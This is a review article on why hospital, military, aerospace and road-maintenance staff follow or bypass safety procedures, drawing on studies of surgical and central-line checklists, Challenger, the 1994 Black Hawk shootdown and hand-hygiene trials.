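# Why staff in high-risk organisations follow or bypass safety procedures, and what applies to AI developers

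## What it means to follow a safety procedure, and how researchers study it

A safety procedure is a written or standing instruction on how to do hazardous work, including when to stop it. Surgical teams, warship crews, aircraft mechanics, refinery operators and laboratory chemists work under such instructions. So do staff at companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI), for instance when they test what a new model can do. Psychologists, sociologists, engineers and management scholars have studied for decades why people follow or bypass these instructions, and they do not always agree on what counts as a failure.

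Units under the same procedure often differ widely in whether they follow it. A unit is the group whose compliance researchers compare, such as a ward, ship, crew, plant, laboratory or team. One well-documented case is the surgical checklist of the World Health Organization (WHO), which is mandatory throughout the UK's National Health Service. It includes a "time-out", a pause before the first incision to confirm the patient and the operation, and a "sign-out" before the patient leaves the theatre. *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist* (2013) reports what observers saw at 294 operations in five hospitals. Teams attempted the time-out in 87.4 per cent of operations overall, but the rate ranged from 42 to 100 per cent between hospitals. The share of time-outs in which the team actively participated ranged from 15 to 93 per cent. Teams attempted the sign-out only 26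 times.

Surgical specialty made no detectable difference to how often teams attempted either step, and the researchers took this as a sign that the cause lay in each hospital's organisational culture. They may be right, but the study covered only five hospitals, and the observers recorded what teams did, not why they did it. The hospitals could also have differed in staffing, in training, or in how well the form fitted the day's work. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015) did find differences between specialties, based on 854 observations in ten hospitals. The evidence that compliance varies is solid, but it is still unclear how much of the variation comes from the people in charge and how much from other differences between workplaces.

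### Slips, violations and workarounds

Some departures from a procedure are slips, such as when a nurse forgets an item on a list. Others are violations, which are deliberate but usually not meant to cause harm. A reminder or a clearer form can prevent slips, but it does little for someone who has decided that the step is pointless.

In *Catching them at it*, Iszatt-White (2007) studied violations among road-maintenance gangs at a large British contractor. She used Rebecca Lawton's 1998 classification, which sorts violations by what causes them. A routine violation is a short cut that people take regularly. For example, the contractor required electricians to work in pairs, with one man at the foot of the lift to watch over the public and his workmate, but a safety adviser suspected that this man often sat in the vehicle and read the paper. A situational violation occurs when conditions make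 it hard to follow the rule and finish the job. One foreman, whose tree-clearing contract had fallen behind, had only one chainsaw operative on site. The foreman ran the saw for longer than he knew he should and brought the contract back on target, but he developed vibration white finger, a painful and disabling condition.

Exceptional violations are responses to rare events that the rule's writers did not anticipate. For example, a road worker might run onto a live carriageway with no warning signs out to reach a driver who has just crashed through the cones. Lawton's remaining type, the erroneous violation, comes from inexperience or a poor understanding of the rule, and is better classed as a mistake.

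Safety researchers often add optimising violations, in which the worker sees a quicker or better way to do the job. Iszatt-White sets Lawton's list of motives beside one by Patrick Hudson and colleagues, who call this motive "seeing the opportunities". The contractor's hard-hat rule encouraged such violations because it applied on every site, even to men who had to run across three motorway lanes carrying a sign. A construction manager called it ridiculous to expect them to do that with a hat bouncing on their heads. A man who took his hat off to cross more safely would be optimising, and he might well be right that it was safer.

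A workaround is an improvised way of getting a task done when the procedure or the tool obstructs it. Some workarounds look like compliance. Drivers leaving one depot pretended to fasten their seat belts as they neared the security check. Operatives estimated their exposure to vibrating tools at the end of the day instead of logging it, which let them finish jobs that the legal limit would have cut short. Their managers tolerated this because enforcement would have meant rescheduling the work or reorganising the gangs. A researcher who measured compliance from the operatives' timesheets would miss the workaround. Iszatt-White calls such behaviour "gambits of compliance", a phrase from the sociologist Egon Bittner.

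### The candidate causes

Six explanations recur in the research, and most disputes about a particular unit are disputes about their relative weight.

- Leadership: what the people in charge expect, reward and let pass. Armed forces use the term command climate for the working atmosphere that a commander creates, including whether bad news is welcome.
- Training: whether people know the procedure and the reason for it. Iszatt-White found that operatives remembered the rules but not the explanations.
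- Tools and the quality of the procedure: whether the equipment works, and whether the instruction fits the job.
- Staffing and workload: whether there are enough qualified people, with enough time and rest.
- Monitoring and sanctions: whether anyone checks, and what happens to a person who departs from the rule or reports a problem.
- Safety maturity: an organisation's supposed stage on a scale from reacting to accidents to anticipating them.

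These causes are hard to separate. Nobody ordered the foreman with the chainsaw to exceed his hours, but his superiors told him how well he was doing at catching up, and he felt what he called an "unspoken pressure". That pressure is a matter of leadership, but the site also had a staffing problem. It had only one saw operative, and the foreman later pushed successfully for more trained men. Leaders also decide on budgets, tools and rosters, so "leadership" can mean the daily conduct of a ward manager or a ship's captain, or decisions about resources made far above them. A finding about one of these is weak evidence about the other.

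Maturity is the loosest of the six. It is usually presented as a series of levels, and a well-known version has five: pathological, reactive, calculative, proactive and generative. Organisations at the lowest level care mainly about not getting caught, while those at the highest look for problems before they occur. The levels can be useful for describing organisations, but using them to explain behaviour risks being circular. Assessors choose an organisation's level partly by looking at how its people treat procedures, so they cannot then cite the level as the reason for that treatment.

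Safety culture is an organisation's lasting shared assumptions and habits about risk. Safety climate is the outward, measurable side of that culture. Researchers measure it by surveying members of a unit about what is expected and rewarded when safety and output conflict.

### How departures become normal

Two theories explain how competent people can move a long way from a standard without noticing. Each grew out of one famous accident.

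The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of the normalisation of deviance from her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986. In this process, people come to see a repeated departure from a standard as acceptable because nothing has gone wrong. Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023) retell the history step by step in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*.

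1. An anomaly appears. Hot gas eroded the O-rings, the rubber seals between segments of the booster rockets. The US space agency, NASA, classed these seals as "Criticality 1": their failure would probably destroy the vehicle or kill people.
2. Managers judge the risk acceptable, and the shuttle comes home. Engineers found erosion after 14 of the 24 missions before the disaster.
3. The accepted anomaly becomes the new baseline. One booster manager later explained that erosion was by then expected, and so no longer counted as something to resolve before the next flight.
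4. Formal barriers give way. The seals' classification placed a constraint on launches, and managers repeatedly waived it, citing earlier successes. The booster contractor, Thiokol, proposed treating the matter as closed, although primary seals had eroded on nine of the last ten flights.
5. The burden of proof reverses. On the eve of the launch, with a forecast of about −1 °C, Thiokol engineers objected that the seals might not work in the cold. Managers told them to provide evidence. They had too few tests below 12 °C to supply it, and the launch went ahead.

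The presidential commission on the Challenger accident had accused NASA managers of breaking internal rules, and Vaughan began her research expecting to write about misconduct. In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), she describes picking the three most controversial alleged violations and discovering, in the thirteenth month of the project, that managers had followed NASA's rules in all three. She concluded that the cause was "mistake, not misconduct". An auditor who checked whether NASA staff had obeyed their procedures for accepting risk could therefore have passed them. Many later writers use Vaughan's term, normalisation of deviance, for rule-breaking that has become habitual, which is different and easier to detect.

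The mechanism seems to have recurred at NASA. Sedlar and colleagues cite a study of shuttle anomaly reports, which found that the number of reports fell over time before both the Challenger accident and the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. The problems had not gone away, so the study's researchers thought that staff had stopped treating them as anomalies. Insulating foam had come off in at least 30 missions before a piece of it fatally damaged Columbia's wing. Sedlar and colleagues found 33 papers that applied the concept to high-risk industries, but most of this literature is conceptual. It shows that the idea fits many accidents after the fact, but does not measure how often the process occurs or leads to harm.

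The term "practical drift" comes from Scott Snook, a US Army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, who defines it in his book *Friendly Fire* as the "slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". The book examines the shootdown of 14 April 1994, when two US Air Force F-15 fighters patrolling the no-fly zone over northern Iraq destroyed two US Army Black Hawk helicopters and killed all 26 people aboard.

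Safeguards against this existed. According to the Los Angeles Times, in *Elaborate Safety Measures Failed to Avert Disaster*, pilots due to fly in the same hostile zone were supposed to meet the day before, aircraft had four means of radio contact, and fighter pilots could identify a target by eye. Drift weakens such a system in stages. Planners write procedures for the whole operation before anyone knows how the daily work will go. Each unit then adjusts them to its own tasks, which works because on most days the units hardly depend on one another. The written procedure doesn't change, and each unit assumes that the others still follow it. That assumption becomes dangerous when the units do depend on one another, as they did on 14 April. *Tragedy*, in The National Interest, recounts that the tasking order for that day held no detailed information about the helicopter flight. The controller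 aboard the AWACS, a radar aircraft that directs air traffic, told the F-15 pilots nothing about it, and they did not know that friendly helicopters were in the airspace they had come to clear.

Other researchers have explained the same accident differently. Leveson, Allen and Storey use it to test a model in which accidents come from inadequate control over safety at each level of an organisation. Eflein opens *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement in Joint Operations* with a 1993 statement by the Secretary of the Air Force that peacekeeping flights needed no special training because pre-mission briefings were sufficient. Eflein judges that view fatally wrong. Drift, weak control and inadequate training could all have contributed, and researchers cannot tell from one accident which mattered most.

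Managers need to check for normalisation of deviance and practical drift in different ways. Normalisation of deviance happens within a group that sees a warning repeatedly, so it is useful to compare the group's current practice with the original standard, preferably through someone who was not present for the earlier exceptions. Practical drift happens between groups, which may not notice it until they rehearse or work together.

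### Rules as limits and rules as resources

Whether drift is always bad depends on what one thinks rules are for. Hale and Borys (2013), in *Working to rule, or working safely?*, reviewed research published since 1986 and found two views of rules. In the first view, experts design rules from above as fixed and comprehensive limits on what workers may do, and managers should suppress violations as bad behaviour. In the second, rules are local and changing, and much of a skilled worker's competence lies in adapting them to situations their writers did not foresee.

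Dekker (2003), in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, describes a dilemma for people doing the job. They can fail by following a procedure when the situation calls for something else, or by adapting it in a way that does not work. People usually find out which error they were close to only from the outcome.

Which view is right may depend on the type of hazard, judging by Iszatt-White's study of road gangs. Some hazards were "invisible", meaning that the harm was delayed or uncertain. Men who used pneumatic drills told her they had done the job for 20 years without trouble, and some did not wear their anti-vibration gloves. Personal experience is a poor guide to such risks, so the rule should take priority. Other hazards were "uncontrollable". On one motorway, a driver had a heart attack, went through a perfectly laid line of cones and killed two people. Compliance is not enough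 to protect workers from such events, and constant attention to the surroundings matters more. She watched two men fill potholes on a busy bend where there was no room to cone off their vehicle. While one wore ear defenders and cut the road surface, the other watched the traffic and pulled him by the arm when a lorry needed to pass.

The shootdown over Iraq shows that it also matters whether other units rely on a procedure. If they do, someone who adapts it alone exposes them to a risk they don't know about. The case for treating rules as limits is therefore strongest when harm is delayed or hidden from the person doing the work, and when others rely on the rule. The case for local judgement is stronger when the hazard is easy to see and changes quickly.

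Real jobs mix these conditions. The man with the saw needed ear defenders to prevent gradual hearing loss, but he also needed to hear lorries, and Iszatt-White concedes that there may be no answer to how a worker should choose in such a case. Hale and Borys propose making such choices less frequent by putting the monitoring and revision of rules at the centre of rule management. The hard-hat rule was eventually revised in this way, with local dispensations that covered the men who ran across the motorway. However, the change came so slowly that operatives were still citing the old rule as a grievance after it had gone. Leemann (2011), in *Practical drift and writing safety rules*, warns rule writers that procedures that are too tight lead to loose behaviour.

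Permission to stop work raises the same difficulty. The contractor's motto was "if it ain't safe, don't do it". A safety adviser thought it was the right message, but pointed out that crossing a high-speed road to put out a sign is not safe and that the men did it anyway. A colleague in human resources complained that people had begun to use the motto to get out of jobs they disliked. Staff on duty who must decide whether a warning justifies halting work need a threshold they can apply, and a motto does not provide one.

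### What each kind of evidence can show

No method gets at both what people do and why they do it across many units, so the evidence on compliance is always partial.

Surveys reach the most people and can compare safety climate across hundreds of units, but they record what respondents are willing to say. Iszatt-White warns of "telling the code", in which workers give the answers expected in their setting. Surveys can also mislead when the same person rates both the boss and their own compliance, because general contentment or resentment will push both ratings in the same direction. The pooled studies address how far survey scores predict behaviour.

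Direct observation comes closer to the behaviour, but samples are small and people may behave better while someone is watching. Ethnography, in which a researcher spends long periods among the people under study, is the best source on motives, but the researcher's presence also affects what people do and say. Iszatt-White had a safety officer or supervisor beside her on the most dangerous sites, the men apologised for swearing in front of her, and she had to avoid looking like a spy for management. She also acknowledges that some stories of rule-breaking came out of her efforts to build rapport. Her study shows convincingly how a violation makes sense to the person who commits it, but it cannot show how often such violations happen at that company or at others.

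Comparative case studies are useful because researchers can compare units that have the same procedure and examine what else differs between them. These studies are the main evidence on leadership. But a comparison of two ships or five refineries leaves far more possible causes than cases. Investigators also usually choose units where something has gone wrong, so they miss units that drifted just as far from the procedure but had no accident.

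Accident inquiries give researchers unmatched access to documents and witnesses, but they are prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more foreseeable after learning that it happened. The commission, the press and at first Vaughan herself read ordinary NASA decisions as violations because they knew the outcome. She corrected the error by using procedural documents from before the accident to reconstruct what each decision had meant at the time. She had more than 122,000 pages of agency documents and some 9,000 pages of interview transcripts from NASA and the commission, and few other organisations keep or release records on that scale. Inquiries that list broken rules have usually not reconstructed decisions this way, so there is reason to treat their lists with some caution.

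Administrative records are the easiest evidence to collect, but they are often the least reliable evidence of compliance. Biffl and colleagues note that hospitals in Colorado reported checklists as standard practice, while a statewide survey indicated inconsistent use. *Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, a review of 26 studies, found that teams started the checklist in more than 90 per cent of cases, but observers recorded widely varying completion rates.

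An international study, *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality*, found that complications fell from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent of patients after hospitals introduced the checklist, and health authorities around the world quickly adopted it. In *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared three-month periods before and after adoption at 101 hospitals, with more than 100,000 procedures in each period. The adjusted risk of death fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, a difference that chance could explain (odds ratio 0.91, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03). The complication rate was almost unchanged, at 3.86 per cent before adoption and 3.82 per cent after.

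These results could mean that the checklist does little or that many teams did not really use it. The medical news site MDedge's *Surgical checklists failed to improve outcomes* carried a line saying that self-reported "100%" compliance was unlikely. Sample size explains only part of the result, because the confidence interval for deaths is wide enough to include a worthwhile benefit, but the one for complications (0.90 to 1.03) excludes anything like the improvement in the international study. A 2024 review, *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, cites a later study of all Scotland's acute hospitals in which the checklist was associated with a 36.6 per cent relative fall in mortality, though it was introduced there as part of a national safety programme that could account for some of the gain. Urbach and colleagues used administrative health data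 and a survey of adoption dates, but they would have needed observers in the operating theatres to tell whether the checklist was ineffective or unused.

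## Intensive care units: the same infection checklist in Michigan and England

Hospitals in Michigan and England tried to prevent the same infection with almost the same short procedure. Both programmes tracked infection rates across many intensive care units, and in England researchers also watched what staff did in 19 of them.

The procedure concerns the central line, a thin tube that a doctor threads into a large vein until its tip lies in or near the heart. Intensive care staff use it to monitor patients and give them drugs. It also gives microbes a way past the skin, either when the doctor inserts the tube or later, through the ports where nurses attach drugs. Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006), in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, cited estimates of 80,000 such infections and up to 28,000 resulting deaths a year in American intensive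 care units. They chose five steps from national guidelines, picking those with the greatest expected effect and the fewest obstacles:

1. Wash your hands.
2. Use full barrier precautions while inserting the line. The doctor wears a sterile gown, gloves, a cap and a mask, and covers the patient with a large sterile drape.
3. Clean the patient's skin with chlorhexidine, an antiseptic.
4. Avoid the femoral vein, in the groin, if another site will do.
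5. Remove any line that the patient no longer needs.

A nurse at the bedside can see whether the doctor follows the first four steps. Removing the line is easier to overlook, because someone has to ask each day whether the patient still needs it.

### The Michigan programme

Pronovost and his colleagues launched the Keystone ICU project in October 2003. Of the 108 units that joined, 103 reported usable data, and those 103 held 85 per cent of Michigan's intensive care beds. Each unit appointed at least one doctor and one nurse to lead the work. Staff put the supplies for inserting a line on a single cart and used a checklist of the steps. If the person inserting the line skipped a step, colleagues were to stop the procedure, except in an emergency. On daily ward rounds, teams discussed removing lines. They also received their own infection counts every month.

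The organisers also wrote to hospital chief executives asking them to stock chlorhexidine. When the project began, only 13 of the 67 hospitals included it in their central-line kits. Six weeks after the letter, 43 had it on their line carts. So before the letter, a doctor who wanted to follow the procedure would have had to go and look for the antiseptic in many of these hospitals.

Researchers count these infections per 1,000 catheter-days. One catheter-day is one patient with a line for one day. Pronovost and colleagues reported that the mean rate fell from 7.7 before the programme to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. The median fell from 2.7 to zero within three months. The mean started much higher than the median because some units had very high rates. After adjustment for hospital size and teaching status, the rate at the end was 66 per cent below the starting level.

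The study had no comparison group, because every team wanted to take part and to choose its own starting date. Forty-eight of the 103 units supplied no data from before the programme, although an analysis restricted to units with complete data gave similar results. The researchers also lacked the money to observe doctors inserting lines. They measured infections instead, and the fall in infections is the basis for inferring that staff had begun to follow the procedure.

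### The English programme and the falling trend

England's National Patient Safety Agency, a government body, ran its own version, Matching Michigan, from April 2009 to March 2011. More than 200 intensive care units took part. *Matching Michigan* (Bion, Richardson and colleagues, 2012) describes the programme as "stepped", meaning that groups of units joined one after another. This design lets researchers compare units already in the programme with units still waiting to join.

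By the end, the infection rate in the adult units had fallen by about 60 per cent, to 1.48 per 1,000 catheter-days, almost exactly Michigan's final figure. But rates had also fallen in units that were still waiting to join, and each new group started at about the rate that the previous group had reached after taking part. If the programme had caused the fall, rates in the waiting units should have stayed roughly the same until they joined. Infections that patients had acquired outside intensive care, which the programme did not target, fell just as fast.

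Bion and his colleagues concluded in *Matching Michigan* that the fall was probably part of a wider trend already under way across the health system. That may slightly understate the programme's effect. The units waiting to join knew the programme was coming and had heard about Michigan's success, so they may have started improving early. England also had less room for improvement. The first group's mean rate was 3.7 at the start, less than half of Michigan's, and in any given month nearly two-thirds of units reported no infections.

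### What "the checklist worked" could mean

Michigan's programme combined five steps, a sheet of paper listing them, and a campaign that persuaded staff to take them seriously. Many people credit the results to "the checklist" without distinguishing between these three parts.

Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013), who observed the English units for *Explaining Matching Michigan*, regard it as beyond serious question that the steps on the checklist prevent infection. They found much less support for the paper checklist itself. Staff in only eight of the 17 participating units they visited understood that they should go through the checklist while the doctor inserted the line, and staff in only two consistently did so. Yet staff in all the units, including two others that had not joined the programme, knew the recommended steps and widely followed them. Michigan's hospitals used more than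 100 versions of the checklist, according to a report cited in *Implementation of a central-line bundle* (Goldman, Rotteau and colleagues, 2021).

*Optimising the community-based approach to healthcare improvement* (Aveling, Martin and colleagues, 2017) reports that each hospital in the Michigan campaign had to send a letter of commitment naming its team, which included the doctor and nurse in charge, a senior manager and an infection-control specialist. The organisers told patients' stories and showed how widely infection rates varied between units, to counter the belief that such infections were an unavoidable part of intensive care. Teams held weekly conference calls for the first six weeks and met every six months at workshops lasting up to two days. Social scientists who later tried to explain the results thought that these contacts had created peer pressure, which the organisers had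 reinforced with occasional threats of sanctions against teams that fell behind.

The English programme had little of this. Each group of units attended two training events of a day or less, some of which were held up by arguments over how to define an infection. The organisers dropped the conference calls because few people joined them, and staff from different units did not meet again. England still reached the same infection rate, so a campaign on Michigan's scale cannot be the only way to achieve it. However, English hospitals had been under government pressure to control infections for years, and the Department of Health had made very similar steps official policy in 2007. The hospitals may have done much of the work of reducing infections before the programme began.

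The English result also casts some doubt on Michigan's. Line infections in the United States had been falling since about 1990, and Michigan had no control group to show how much of its improvement would have happened anyway. Pronovost and colleagues replied that similarly large falls had not occurred outside Michigan during the study, though they had no data from Michigan units that did not take part. Dixon-Woods and colleagues cite two later studies that offer some support for the Michigan result. In a randomised trial, hospitals that adopted the programme improved faster than the trend. A comparison of 95 Michigan hospitals with 364 others in the region found a fall in deaths in hospital, but no significant difference in the fall in deaths within 30 days.

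The Michigan programme as a whole therefore probably did reduce infections, although the trend may account for a good part of the gain. None of these studies isolates the effect of the checklist. Hospital managers who copied only the checklist would be relying on the part of the programme with the least evidence behind it. Complications barely changed after Ontario hospitals adopted surgical checklists, which is a reason to take that risk seriously.

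### Why English units responded differently

Dixon-Woods and her colleagues spent about 910 hours observing in the 19 English units and interviewed 98 members of staff. One co-author, Julian Bion, had been the programme's senior clinical lead, which could have made the team more generous to it, but they classed 11 of the 17 participating units as "low impact". They classed five as "boosted", meaning that staff credited the programme with strengthening work already under way, and one as "transformed".

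These labels describe how much staff attributed their behaviour to the programme, not how well they complied. Some low-impact units had followed the steps well for years. In others, practice was less consistent and seemed to depend on which senior doctors were on duty.

The researchers thought agreement among senior doctors and nurses was perhaps the most important influence on how a unit responded. In the transformed unit, a young consultant (a fully qualified senior hospital doctor in Britain) persuaded his fellow consultants to follow the procedure and insist that junior doctors did too. He had a nurse observe every insertion, including those by consultants. At first he chose senior nurses, because they would be more confident about interrupting, and he made sure that junior staff saw them do it.

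Support from one consultant was not enough. A nurse in another unit said that one consultant loved the programme and six refused to use it. Small details could provoke resistance. Some consultants saw no good evidence for wearing a hat and mask during insertion, which made them doubt the other instructions too. One junior doctor admitted inserting lines with no protection except gloves, because a particular consultant did it that way and would make the day miserable for anyone who didn't. This violated the written procedure, but the junior doctor was following the only instruction that anyone on the ward enforced.

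Nurses' authority depended heavily on backing from consultants. Junior doctors inserted most of the lines, and nurses were often best placed to see a missed step. A nurse in one unit said that staff could order junior doctors to put on a gown and mask because everyone knew the lead consultant wanted it as much as the nurses did.

Infection data helped some units and made others complacent. Staff in the transformed unit had assumed they had no particular problem. They were shocked into action when they learned their rate was high, and later saw it fall to zero. Elsewhere, doctors dismissed high rates as bad data or took low rates as proof that nothing needed to change, even when nobody had counted infections carefully enough to know the real rate. Only three of the 17 units displayed their rates where all staff could see them. Hospital executives could make matters worse. One senior nurse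 said their emails demanding missing figures had sent staff back to ticking boxes, with no interest in how anyone inserted a line.

Equipment explains less of the variation between units in England than it might have in Michigan. Most English units already had a dedicated cart or a ready-made pack, and staff in all of them routinely used chlorhexidine. A cart or pack may well have been necessary, but most units had one whether or not they responded to the programme.

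Past campaigns had left many staff suspicious. The government had required hospitals to report certain infections since 2001, and from 2009 some hospitals risked losing income if they could not show compliance. Many staff remembered these efforts as harsh, and some feared that managers would use the new data to shame them. Staff in one unit resented the programme's national origin, and somebody there crossed out "Matching Michigan" on a file and wrote "Exceeding Michigan". But leaders in the boosted units used the programme's official status to ask for resources and to tell reluctant colleagues that good practice was now compulsory.

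The evidence that leadership made the difference is persuasive but not conclusive. The researchers visited each unit only briefly, did not audit compliance, and did not examine the effects of unit size or the number of doctors and nurses. A well-staffed unit might be more likely to have an energetic leader and also find the procedure easier to follow. The transformed unit also had more to gain than most, because its infection rate was high and earlier attempts to lower it had failed. With only one such unit, researchers cannot tell how much of the change was due to the consultant's skill and how much to the opportunity he had.

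### How staff challenge one another

Both the Michigan checklist and the transformed unit's observers relied on someone being willing to interrupt a colleague. Tarrant, Leslie and colleagues (2017), in *A qualitative study of speaking out about patient safety concerns*, used the observations and interviews from the same 19 units to examine how staff challenge each other. Most challenges were small and came before any harm was done.

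The gentlest corrections were phrased as offers of help. When a doctor picked up the port of a central line without cleaning it, a nurse said that she would fetch a wipe. The doctor could treat the lapse as an oversight, and neither of them had to mention a rule. People of roughly equal standing used humour to similar effect. Staff spoke sharply when they saw immediate danger, as when a senior anaesthetist told a junior doctor who had pierced an artery to stop.

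A polite challenge is also easy to refuse. One nurse held out a gown to a consultant who was standing over a patient while a junior doctor tried to insert a line. He said no four times. She left the gown on the edge of the trolley in case he changed his mind, but he never put it on. In another unit, a nurse said she doubted that a patient needed a line, but the doctor ignored her, struggled to insert one and failed. She was challenging a medical judgement, which a nurse may find harder than challenging a missing gown.

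If a mild challenge failed, senior staff could escalate. One senior nurse embarrassed surgeons in front of their trainees after speaking to them quietly had no effect. Another reported a doctor to the medical director for repeatedly failing to wash his hands, and said that the next day the doctor "virtually stripped off and showered". Junior nurses had fewer options, and in some hospitals it was unthinkable for a nurse to challenge a doctor.

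Some people chose not to speak up. An infection-control nurse noticed doctors wearing watches, which the rules prohibited, but said nothing because she was there to collect data and needed to stay welcome on the unit. A junior doctor was also wary of correcting nurses. He said he would find it much easier to correct another doctor, because a nurse might take it as bullying.

The same pressures can also enforce the wrong behaviour. When a junior doctor asked for a surgical cap before inserting a line, as good practice required, two consultants joked that he should get his "lucky hat". In another unit, doctors on the morning round shouted to patients from behind the red line around each bed, because stepping over it would have meant putting on an apron. This kept to the letter of the rule, and nobody objected.

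Tarrant and colleagues conclude that training staff in communication is not enough, because the result of a challenge depends on rank, relationships and what senior people tolerate. Their examples support this, though they did not count how often challenges succeeded or link challenges to infection rates. They interviewed 34 consultants and 28 senior nurses but only eight staff nurses, so they heard least from the people with the least power to challenge.

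### Differences within one hospital

Comparing units within one hospital removes some of the differences between institutions. Goldman and colleagues studied three units of a 300-bed Canadian children's hospital between 2017 and 2019, through 74 interviews and about 50 hours of observation. The procedure mainly covered the daily care of lines already in place. Its required steps included checking the dressing, handling the line in a standard way, and discussing each day whether the patient still needed it. Executives had made these infections a priority for the whole hospital, but the three units responded differently.

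Staff in the intensive care unit had been working on the problem for years, and some thought the new procedure was less strict than their own. In the medical specialty unit, some of those treating cancer patients believed infections were inevitable in children with so little immunity. They were partly right, because the hospital's count included infections that enter through damaged mucous membranes, and good line care was not expected to prevent those. The surgeons mostly regarded line care as other people's job, and one did not know the ward's infection rate.

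The daily discussion was easiest where staff already had a regular time for it. In the intensive care unit, nurses could use a prepared sheet during joint ward rounds to ask whether a child still needed the line. Surgeons did their rounds at varying times, so surgical nurses had no regular occasion to ask. They also found the question pointless when a child clearly needed the line until an operation the following week.

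Workload made the procedure hard to follow even for people who believed in it. Intensive care nurses were supposed to carry out line care in pairs. One described a room with six babies and three nurses, where feeds, medicines and the evening handover all fell within about two hours and nobody was free to be the second person. An educator on the surgical unit complained that managers kept adding five-second checks, and that the time added up after a hundred of them.

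National figures for England may reflect a similar effect on a larger scale. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* (Conroy, Mazzella and colleagues, 2025) reports that line infections rose from 1.7 per 1,000 catheter-days in 2019/20 to 3.3 in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, and had fallen to 2.2 by 2022/23. Overstretched staff may have skipped steps, but patients were also sicker, and many units had stopped reporting.

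The Canadian hospital had trouble finding out whether staff followed the procedure. At first each unit audited itself, and one nurse admitted that when she audited a friend, she ticked the boxes without watching every detail. The hospital then sent in central auditors, who recorded lower compliance, though some units were reluctant to let them in. Infections across the hospital still fell by 30 per cent. Because all three units improved, and Goldman and colleagues could not match their observations to each unit's results over time, their study explains why compliance was difficult better than why infections fell.

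A more closely matched comparison comes from a children's hospital in Ankara, though it concerns contact precautions rather than central lines. Bayhan, Alghoosen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of healthcare workers' compliance with contact isolation precautions and associated factors*, studied whether staff wore gowns and gloves and washed their hands as required with patients who carry certain infections. Two of the units they observed had 16 beds each, similar patients, the same consultants and the same chief physician. Junior doctors rotated between the two units every month, while the nurses stayed in one unit.

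Observers scored staff on five steps. Staff in the first unit completed two steps or fewer in 25.9 per cent of observations, compared with 4.3 per cent in the second. Staff in the two units completed all five almost equally often, in 30.1 and 31.4 per cent of observations.

The two units shared the same senior doctors, so those doctors cannot explain this difference. The permanent nurses are a more plausible source. Bayhan and colleagues suggest that local safety culture or day-to-day reinforcement played a part, but they inferred this by ruling out other explanations and measured neither. They describe the units' workloads as comparable but list workload among the things they did not evaluate. They also observed some people more than once, and the difference comes from 37 poor scores in one unit and eight in the other, so a few careless individuals could have produced much of it.

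## Hospital hand washing: experiments on leadership, fatigue and monitoring

Hand washing is easier to study than the central-line procedure because it is a single step that staff repeat dozens of times a day. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis required staff at the Vienna General Hospital to wash their hands, and Grant and Hofmann (2011) report in *It's Not All About Me* that the death rate from childbed fever fell from 18.3 to 1.3 per cent. Hospital staff today all know the rule, but studies usually find that they wash less than half as often as they should.

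Researchers can also count compliance precisely. Steiny Wellsjo (2021), in *Simple Actions, Complex Habits*, examined electronic records of hospital workers, most of them nurses, who had an average of 68 occasions to wash in a 12-hour shift. Under the guidelines, they were always supposed to wash or sanitise their hands when entering a patient's room and again when leaving. A researcher can therefore compare the same nurse at the start and end of a shift, or the same ward before and after its manager makes a change.

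Dutch researchers used random assignment to test leadership. American researchers studied fatigue and monitoring using records of ordinary work, so their findings are more open to other explanations.

### A randomised trial of leadership

The Dutch trial covered all 67 inpatient nursing wards in three hospitals. The researchers randomised whole wards, since nurses on the same ward influence one another. They compared two six-month programmes, which Huis, Holleman and colleagues (2013) describe in *Explaining the effects of two different strategies for promoting hand hygiene*.

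The researchers assigned 37 wards to a standard programme of education, reminders and feedback. Nurses received leaflets and could take an online quiz, and posters went up around the wards. Managers twice received bar charts comparing their ward's compliance with the hospital's. The researchers also checked that each ward had suitable products and washing facilities.

The researchers assigned the other 30 wards to the same programme plus work on leadership and social norms. Ward managers had four hours of training in coaching and motivating nurses. They were to make hand washing a priority and discuss the ward's results with the team. At three meetings, led by the manager and an outside coach, nurses set a shared target and learned how to correct a colleague and take correction well. Some nurses also acted as informal leaders who set an example.

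Student observers unobtrusively recorded 10,785 occasions when nurses should have washed their hands. The table shows the average percentage of those occasions on which they did. Ten wards declined the leadership programme and received only the standard one, so the table groups wards both by the programme the researchers assigned them and by the programme they received.

| Wards | Before | Directly after | Six months later |
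|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the standard programme (37) | 21.8 | 40.4 | 45.9 |
| Assigned to the leadership programme (30) | 19.1 | 53.1 | 52.1 |
| Received only the standard programme (47) | 21.5 | 40.7 | 44.1 |
| Received the leadership programme (20) | 20.7 | 58.6 | 59.5 |

Compliance roughly doubled on the wards assigned to the standard programme. Every ward received some programme, so the trial cannot show how much of that rise would have happened without one. The added effect of the leadership work was about 13 percentage points directly afterwards and had fallen to six points six months later.

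The difference at six months is less certain. When Huis and colleagues compared ward averages, chance could explain it (p = 0.187). The trial's main analysis, which used individual observations and allowed for similarities between nurses on the same ward, gave clearer evidence for the leadership programme (odds ratio 1.64, 95 per cent confidence interval 1.33 to 2.02). The programme probably helped, but its lasting benefit could be modest.

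The gap is much larger if one counts only the wards that took part, and Huis and colleagues suggest that the original comparison may have understated what the programme can do. However, one might expect compliance to improve less under any programme on the ten wards that declined. Two had no ward manager, two were reorganising, one had a manager with no time for anything more, two objected to the timing, and three had projects they considered more important. The published averages imply that compliance on these wards was only about 37 per cent at the final measurement, below the 45.9 per cent on wards assigned to the standard programme, although chance could explain that difference too. A hospital introducing the programme should expect some wards to be unable or unwilling to join, so comparing all wards as assigned is a better guide to what the hospital would gain.

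### What the process evaluation could explain

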